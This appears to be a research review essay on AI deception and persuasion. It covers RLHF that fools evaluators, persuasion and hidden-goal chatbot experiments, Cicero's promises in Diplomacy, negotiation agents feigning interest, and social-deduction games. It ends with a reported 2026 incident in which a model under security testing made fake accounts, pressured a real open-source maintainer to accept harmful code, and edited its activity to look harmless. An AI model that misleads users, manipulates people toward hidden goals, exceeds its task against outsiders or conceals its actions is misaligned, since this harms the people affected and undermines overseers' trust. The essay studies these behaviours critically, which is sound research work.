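The point about evaluators' time has some merit, since real evaluators often can't check everything. However, the evaluators in the human study could consult the passage, while the reward model had no access to it. Judges in the earlier research that Wen and colleagues were following didn't see the whole story either, but they had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine. The point about time also doesn't explain why the model itself should lack the information it needed to answer. The original paper mentioned neither restriction and said that the behaviour arose from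 "standard, innocuous practices", so readers could not have known that the model had no way to work out the correct answer to most questions.

### How much of the result survives

Neither side disputes that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues write that it clearly does, and Carroll also co-wrote the study of the booking chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a later theoretical paper, supports the same conclusion by setting out conditions under which preference data biases the reward and changes how the trained model behaves.

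The re-examination also does not change the result of the reading task, in which 35 people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the increase from 42.9% to 58.5% is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, because the training gave the model little to gain from being right. The repaired experiment suggests that when a model can find the correct answer and the reward model can check it, accuracy is the easier way to earn a reward.

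Still, although the original experiment with shortened stories is misleading about RLHF in general, it may fairly represent what happens when questions are too hard for a model. There too, the model can't find the right answer and can only improve its argument, and evaluators are likely to have trouble checking it.

The programming result has held up better. Its main weakness is that the training reward came from two easy tests rather than human feedback, so it shows that a model trained against a weak check can learn to fool people who check in a similarly weak way. This finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, but it is useful because people often check code with a few simple tests. The study also had only ten evaluators, and the increase in errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

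A separate experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, but the model also made more unverified claims and did more "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). On a test of political neutrality, these increases were only about four percentage points each. The figures measure how often such language appeared, not whether it misled anyone.

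The most useful missing experiment would test how well people can spot the repaired reading model's mistakes. The model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and Wen and colleagues' central claim was that wrong answers had become more convincing. Its higher accuracy shows that it makes fewer mistakes, but people might find the remaining ones harder to spot than the mistakes it made before training.

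## Experiments in which chatbots try to steer people

The models that fooled their evaluators had learned to win approval without being asked to change anyone's mind. In other experiments, researchers give a chatbot that goal and measure how far it succeeds with real people. Most of these experiments show what a chatbot can do when told to persuade people, and only a few involve any learning.

### How the experiments work

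A volunteer first rates a belief, usually from 0 to 100, or rates several options in a decision. A computer then randomly assigns the volunteer to a chatbot with a goal or to a comparison group. The chatbot's goal is in its system prompt, which contains instructions that a developer gives it before the conversation and that the volunteer can't see. After several exchanges, the volunteer rates the belief again. In some experiments, the volunteer also decides what to do with a small sum of money.

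Suppose support for a policy averages 50 in both groups at the start. Afterwards it averages 62 among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 52 among people who talked to a chatbot about something else. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway. (An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.)

These experiments measure different things depending on what the comparison group does. If the group chats about an unrelated topic, the result is the effect of persuasion compared with no persuasion. If it talks to a helpful chatbot, the result is the difference between the effects of good and bad advice. If it reads one-sided material, the result is the effect that conversation adds.

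A chatbot told to persuade uses skills it already has, and succeeding or failing does not change it. To show that a system learns to steer people, researchers have to let the changes in people's opinions affect its later behavior.

### Training on changed opinions

The largest experiments of this kind come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

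To train for persuasion, the researchers built a reward model from 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's opinion. The model predicts how much a person's opinion will change, based on the conversation so far. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored as most persuasive.

The method resembles that of Dezfouli and colleagues, but here only the reward model learned. The chatbot didn't change, so without the reward model it would have been no more persuasive than before.

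Using a reward model to select among drafts added 2.32 points to the average persuasive effect of two versions of Meta's Llama model. The smaller version's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. With commercial models the average gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that selecting among them made little difference.

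The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The reason may be that some conversations succeed because the person was easy to persuade, and copying what the chatbot said doesn't help persuade anyone else.

Selection by the reward model also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, although nobody had rewarded falsehoods. Another language model checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the two versions, so outsiders can't tell what caused either change.

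The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. Of eight instructions on how to persuade, the most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to present facts, compared with 78% otherwise, which may be because a model that has to produce many facts starts to run out of true ones.

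The number of claims doesn't seem to explain most of the reward model's effect, though. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32 points. The rate may not apply exactly here, but the reward model apparently learned something else about which replies persuade people, and it isn't clear what.

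Giving the chatbot information about the person, such as their age, party and initial opinion, added less than half a point. Such information made more difference in the study by Williams and colleagues, perhaps because gameable users and other users rewarded opposite replies, whereas a good argument about housing policy may work on nearly everyone.

### Against debaters and canvassers

A second study from the institute, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), used commercial models without further training. The researchers gave the models the instruction that had worked best in 2025 and compared them with people who were good at persuasion and had reason to try hard. These people included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters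 chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament with 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive, and hired canvassers from a fundraising firm.

| Who did the persuading | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from the tournament | 7.2 |
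| Debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims than before. They still fell well short of the AI, and their improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

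The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, but not that the extra facts persuade people. The restriction changed both the length and the speed of replies, and a long, instant reply may also give people less chance to think of objections. People may also object less to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people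 said that AI has no real opinion, or a fixed one, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

The result also applies only to typed conversation. Debaters and canvassers mostly speak, and people speak much faster than they type, so the AI's advantage could be smaller in a spoken debate.

Volunteers could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly the volunteer felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

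In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity. Giving up money is more convincing evidence than moving a slider, although it is easier to give away money you have just received.

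Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The 2025 study had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

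In the experiments closest to manipulation, researchers give a chatbot a goal that users don't know about, and users then ask it for advice. This differs from experiments in which a chatbot openly argues for a policy.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to imagine a decision, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One chatbot tried to help. A second secretly tried to steer the person toward a harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of tactics from psychology, such as charm and guilt trips.

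| | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial decisions: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional decisions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional decisions: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the first figure and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the second. The gap is large either way.)

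The list of tactics made no difference to how many people chose badly, but it may have made the chatbot's manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the third chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the second. At least three quarters of the people in every group still found their chatbot helpful.

The study's decisions were imaginary, so bad choices had no real consequences and people had little reason to check the advice. The study also had no group that decided without a chatbot, so it measures only the difference between the effects of a harmful adviser and a helpful one. Its findings about who is vulnerable are weaker. For example, the link between trusting AI and making worse financial decisions was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

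Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, in which participants believed their own bonus was at stake. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the same goal but no assigned tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the study measured how much more a conversation influenced people than biased reading material did.

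In discussions of public policy, 30.3% of the first version's messages contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. In a financial task, people who had talked to either version were more likely than card readers to stake bonus money on their investment plan. But in a health task, where people chose between two invented food supplements, the second version was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already leaned towards. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

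These findings are a problem for anyone who wants to detect manipulation by looking for manipulative language. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach in an experiment where 1,035 people asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, a benevolent one or none, and in each case it either did or didn't receive a profile of the person. If someone said they were lonely, for instance, the harmful goal was to make them depend on the chatbot.

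The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to the conversations. None of the scores tracked how much people's beliefs had changed. However, the researchers counted changes in either direction, which could hide a real relationship, because someone who saw through the chatbot and moved away from its goal would count as much as someone who fell for it. Changes in some of the beliefs are also poor measures of harm. One belief was that AI tools in education can help people learn, which a person could reasonably come to accept.

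Language models did better when asked to predict the belief change itself, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. A company could use such predictions to find conversations that need checking. But the reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study made the same kind of prediction to pick persuasive replies, so a good detector could also be used to steer people.

A follow-up experiment tested whether warnings help people resist manipulation. All 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, but some used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages and explained what goal they might serve. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people who saw these warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal.

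In poker, a good bluffing strategy still works on an opponent who knows how often the player bluffs. The experiment didn't quite test the equivalent, because the interface revealed this particular chatbot's goal, which is more like showing the opponent a card. A closer test would be to tell people that a certain share of chatbots have hidden goals and let them work out whether theirs is one of them. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the warnings would make people distrust good advice too.

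### Arguing for conspiracy theories

An advocate for a false belief might be at a disadvantage, since the truth usually has better arguments for it. To test this, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). The study had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

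The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and was about as persuasive, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. In the first experiment, however, debunking produced large shifts in belief more often than promotion did. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards its position, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

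People also preferred the chatbot that misled them, rating its arguments as stronger and its manner as less adversarial than the truthful chatbot's in both experiments. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat plausible, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings would be rewarding it for misleading people.

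In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was still about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories, but when it argued for them, belief rose by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of those conversations, the chatbot didn't promote the theory as instructed and often argued against it instead. Belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average.

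Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to these refusals, but their figures suggest a more even split. Without the refusals, the average rise is about 7.8 points, which would mean that a little more than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 came from weaker arguments and the rest from refusals. The split matters because a refusal protects the person completely, whereas a chatbot that complies can still mislead them a good deal with facts that are individually true.

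The last experiment compared four commercial models. The researchers gave all of them permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | How often it did so | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

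GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote. Its developer had evidently found a way to make a capable model resist such instructions, though later versions of any of these models may behave differently. Of the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect. This fits the 2025 finding that inventing evidence doesn't by itself make a model more persuasive.

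Corrections worked well. At the end of each session, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. But these corrections came immediately and from the people running the study, and someone misled at home might never get one. If a chatbot misleads people with only true statements, a correction would also have to supply the missing context, because there is no false claim to rebut.

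People were also less willing to share false beliefs than true ones. In the last experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After they talked to a chatbot that argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued in favour, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, which wasn't statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

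### Does any of this work outside a study?

All these experiments used recruited participants. The conversations with debaters and AI models lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would discuss housing policy with a stranger's chatbot for that long without pay.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that success in experiments has not translated into influence in the world. He reasons that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and he sees no evidence of them. He thinks AI can't make people listen, even though it can win the argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in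 *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion, qualified with "probably", and warns that AI's persuasive ability is surprisingly hard to measure.

A chatbot's total effect depends on how many people will talk to it. Of 8,000 people, only 73 were willing to talk about politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*. If a conversation moved each of those 73 people by 13 points, the average effect across all 8,000 would be about 0.12 points. If the effect on each person then faded to 1.9 points, the average would be less than 0.02. A campaign might do better with a short written message. In the 2025 study, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation, so the message would have a larger total effect if it reached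 twice as many people.

An average effect of a tenth of a point would be too small to see in election results or opinion polls. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to talk with voters. So the lack of visible effects is good evidence that AI hasn't changed public opinion dramatically, but poor evidence that it isn't persuading anyone.

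People may also become harder to persuade as they learn to recognise arguments written by AI. There is little evidence of this so far, since researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

A stronger reply is that chatbots people already use don't face the problem of reach, because they don't have to find an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. They are more like the people who asked Sabour and colleagues' chatbots for advice than like voters who get unwanted texts from a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give a good deal of power to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

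Regular use might also make up for the fading. A change of opinion that shrinks by 85% in ten months would matter more if the same chatbot brought up the subject every week. Experiments with single conversations can't measure this. Over longer periods, attachment to a chatbot may matter more than the quality of its arguments. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, Gausen (2025) reports that over time people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less.

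The objection is therefore convincing for campaign chatbots but much less so for assistants with a hidden goal. The experiments leave little doubt that many people would follow an assistant's bad advice. But they can't show how often widely used assistants have a hidden goal that their developer gave them, or something similar that came from training on users' approval.

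## Diplomacy, hidden-role games and a security test that reached real people

Unlike the people who asked the hidden-goal chatbots for advice, players of the board game Diplomacy always have reason to expect a trick. Seven players, each in charge of a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at once. No promise is binding, and betraying an ally at the right moment is part of the game.

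Diplomacy's rules allow lying, just as poker's allow bluffing, but lying in Diplomacy depends more on trust. Two poker players have nothing to gain from discussing their cards, because any message that helped the speaker would hurt a listener who believed it. Diplomacy players need allies, so they have a reason to listen to each other, and a false promise can work because players keep many of their other promises.

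### How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league, where it negotiated with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play alone would not have been enough, because it can produce habits that human allies don't share or understand. Cicero therefore also learned from records of 125,261 games between people, including nearly 13 million messages.

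It had two main parts, a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. In each negotiation period they worked together as follows:

1. The planner predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and picks a move for Cicero.
2. It passes the language model an "intent", which lists the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it would like the recipient to make, chosen from those the recipient might plausibly agree to.
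3. The language model writes a message that fits the intent.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.
5. The planner starts again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, Cicero plays its latest plan.

Cicero's language model learned how messages relate to moves from human messages labelled with the moves they were about. The researchers had another program predict those moves from the conversation, and trained that program only on cases where the player didn't seem to be lying. They didn't use the moves people went on to make because, if someone promised support and then attacked, the model would have learned that friendly words go with attacks. Experts checked Cicero's messages in 126 situations, before any filtering, and found that 93% were consistent with its plan. For a version of the model without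 information about the board or the plan, the figure was 76%.

"Honest" thus meant only that Cicero's messages about its moves for the current turn were supposed to match its plan at that moment. For later turns, the intended moves came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about the next game year was not based on the planner's output.

The planner could also change its mind, and earlier promises did little to stop it. Cicero chose the move $a$ with the highest value of

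$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is how good the move is for Cicero, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would make it after the same conversation, and $\lambda$ is 0.003. People often do what they have just agreed to do, so $\tau$ tends to be higher for promised moves. Suppose it is 90% for keeping a promise and 1% for breaking it. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln 90 ≈ 0.0135. If $u$ is Cicero's expected share of the points in a game, Cicero will break the promise whenever that gains it a little over one percentage point.

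Because Cicero based its messages on its real plans, they could also warn the players it meant to attack. One of the filters therefore estimated how each possible message would change the other players' moves, and dropped messages that made Cicero's planned move less valuable. If Cicero had decided to attack an ally, it would tend not to mention the attack, and the ally would go on relying on what Cicero had said before.

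Cicero played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The website told users that the site had taken part in AI research, but nobody told these players they were facing a program until the study was over. Like the people who lost money to the poker program Patrick, they had accepted deception from their opponents without knowing that one of them was a program.

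### Did Cicero lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab". Park and colleagues dispute both statements in *AI Deception*, citing logs of Cicero's games.

In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England seemed to believe this, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero planned to betray England before making the promise, so a later change of plan can't explain the betrayal. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, it replied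 that it had expected Russia to attack first.

A third example did not involve moves in the game. Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These messages were false or misleading, and Lewis's "never" is hard to defend without relying on the word "intentionally". Whether Cicero planned the deception is less clear. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn's moves and had no model of how a conversation might build a relationship it could exploit later, even though the sequence of messages looks like a scheme. The check against Cicero's plans may not have covered the promise to England, because the promise also depended on what a third player did and an intent could list only the moves of Cicero and the recipient. The intents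 also had no bearing on the message about a girlfriend, which most likely came from the language model imitating human players, who have phones and girlfriends.

Park and colleagues' own definition of deception requires only a regular pattern, not a plan, but a few striking examples can't show how regular Cicero's behaviour was. According to the original paper, Cicero occasionally contradicted its plans. In a test, the filter for such messages caught only 65% of them, while removing 24% of all messages. If 7% of messages contradicted the plan before filtering, as in the experts' sample, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent would still have contradicted it. Many of these would have been mistakes that helped nobody.

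### Counting broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured how often Cicero broke its word. They organised 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time, the players knew that at least one opponent was a program. They entered their planned moves before each negotiation, and marked any lies they told and any messages they received that they thought were lies.

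The researchers trained a program to translate messages into moves. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised a move and didn't make it. Persuasion counted as successful if a player switched from their original plan to a move another player had suggested.

| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 5,151 | 2,276 |
| Broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
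| Marked as a lie by the sender | no data | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Thought to be a lie by the recipient | 14.4% | no data | 7.1% |
| Successful attempts at persuasion | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

(The paper gives 3.7% and 0.6% for the lies that people marked, because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. The table divides each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient.)

Cicero broke commitments less often than people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Players were poor at detecting lies. They marked 162 messages between people as lies, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. A random selection of 162 messages would have included about three.

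These figures fit both accounts of Cicero, which conflict less than the dispute suggests. At a rate of 0.76%, the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the 2022 league would include about 40 broken commitments. Critics could find many examples in the logs, although a human player would probably have broken more commitments.

The comparison is rough, though. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked their detector by hand, only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also can't recognise a false offer of an alliance, because the offer doesn't mention a particular move. People marked lies in their own messages to Cicero, and these were more than four times as many as the broken commitments the detector found, so most lies in Diplomacy are probably of kinds it misses. Since nobody could ask Cicero to mark its own lies, the finding that people are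 "more deceptive" than Cicero is well supported only for promises about specific moves.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages may have had little to do with it. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, researchers let some copies send messages and kept the others silent. The most useful form of communication was worth about 0.2 extra supply centres, and the true effect could have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. These results are only indirect evidence against Park and colleagues' suggestion that repeated deception helped Cicero to a crushing victory in one of its games, since people may respond to messages in ways that copies of Cicero don't. Cicero's low success rate at persuasion is also hard to interpret, because players could usually tell by the end of a game which opponents were programs, and may have ignored advice they would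 have taken from a person.

### Feigning interest in a worthless item

Five years before Cicero, Lewis had worked on a program that learned to mislead people in words without being asked to. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. If the two sides failed to agree, both got nothing.

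The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made them fluent but too ready to compromise. The researchers improved them with reinforcement learning and planning. In reinforcement learning, a program negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitator and became more likely to repeat whatever had earned it points. When both sides kept learning, their language drifted away from English. In planning, the program drafted ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

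Some of the improved programs pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up later as if it were a concession. A negotiator who admits to wanting only the books has nothing to offer in return, so it helps to claim the hats as well and then trade them for the books.

Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "learnt to deceive" without any human design. They point out that a model that only imitated the mostly honest people in the data would rarely produce a deceptive message, but that such a message may still earn a high reward. Planning can therefore select it. The planner chooses messages based on the partner's predicted response, which is closer to intending a false belief than repeating a phrase that earned a reward before. Cicero's developers also combined imitation with planning, but they had the planner choose the moves first and the language model describe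 them.

The programs did much better against the imitator than against people, who had been told that they were negotiating with other people.

| Program | Average score against the imitator | Average score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

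(The program's score comes first, and a failed negotiation counts as 0.)

With both improvements, the program nearly doubled its partner's score when the partner was the imitator. Against people, it outscored its partners only slightly and earned no more than the plain imitator had. It got good terms when it reached a deal, but people walked away from it more often. As with the adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, some of what worked on a model of people failed on real people. The scores don't isolate the effect of feigned interest, because the programs used other tactics too.

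### Language models with a secret role

More recent research mostly uses games in which some players have a secret role and lie to protect it. *Lies We Can See* (2026) calls these games the standard way to study deception by language models that act as agents. In Among Us, for example, most players are crewmates who have to finish simple tasks on a spaceship. A few are impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without being identified. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to throw out.

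Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version, each with four to eight players. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, an older model from Meta. The instructions gave each player its role and goal. The researchers sorted deceptive statements into falsification (saying something untrue), concealment (leaving something out) and equivocation (being vague enough to deny any particular meaning later).

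Nearly all the deception was equivocation, and outright lies were rare. Deception became more common when a player was under suspicion, but it wasn't reliably linked to winning. Impostors won more often than crewmates because crewmates had to coordinate their votes and often failed to, so impostors may not have needed to lie well.

Being vague can be a good strategy for impostors in this game. An impostor who claims to have been in a certain room can be contradicted by anyone who was really there, so it is safer to say that everybody should stay alert. But a weak language model may also be vague because it has lost track of the game. Vagueness is a sign of deception only to the extent that impostors are vague more often than crewmates, who have nothing to hide.

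How much deception a study finds depends heavily on what it counts as deception. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), which compares models with people in the party game Mafia, treats everything a mafia member says as a lie. It measures how good the lies are by how often GPT-4 Turbo can identify the mafia from a transcript. This measure allows comparison with human games, but a low identification rate could mean that the models lie well or that GPT-4 Turbo has trouble reading games played by models. *WOLF* (2025) uses the similar game Werewolf and labels each statement separately, with one label from the speaker and others from the rest of the players. The speaker's label is useful only if a model can report accurately on its own lies.

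*Lies We Can See* moves Among Us into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, where models have to watch each other move and can deceive through their actions as well as their words. Park and colleagues mention that an earlier program, DeepMind's AlphaStar, learned to feint in the strategy game StarCraft II. It sent troops towards a place it was not going to attack, to distract an opponent who could see only part of the map. The game's rules allow this, much as poker's rules allow bluffing.

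In these studies, people are rarely the ones being deceived. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), 44 people took part without knowing that some players were programs, but the programs were on the honest side and their human opponents were the liars. Games between models are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would fool a person. They are even weaker evidence of how readily it would try, because the rules assign the impostor its role and all the players know that someone is lying. When every player has to claim to be innocent, the others learn nothing from the claim, and an impostor who makes it is doing what the game requires.

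### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026, a model deceived someone who wasn't playing any game. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a security exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had internet access and the developers' usual safeguards against misuse were off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

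In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project. It created several fake accounts and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of trying to complete a difficult task, and acknowledges that its set-up contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as impossible within the limits of the exercise. AISI also hadn't told the model to leave outsiders alone, having thought this unnecessary for models with safety training.

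During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise. If it had believed this, its behaviour would resemble an impostor's lies in Among Us, and correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode. As in the original test, they condensed the record of the run into a summary, which they ended just before the model submitted the code. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the responses, so nothing reached the internet.

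The added information did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers stopped and asked it about the situation, it said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, once it had about four additions. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

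A lack of evidence that the maintainer was real is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Mythos 5 attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, which Williams and colleagues also saw in their trained chatbots. Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's use of AI tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use them too. When Järviniemi's group asked models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument the group found favoured the maintainer being simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The group thinks that training which rewards completing tasks may be responsible, but had no access to its details.

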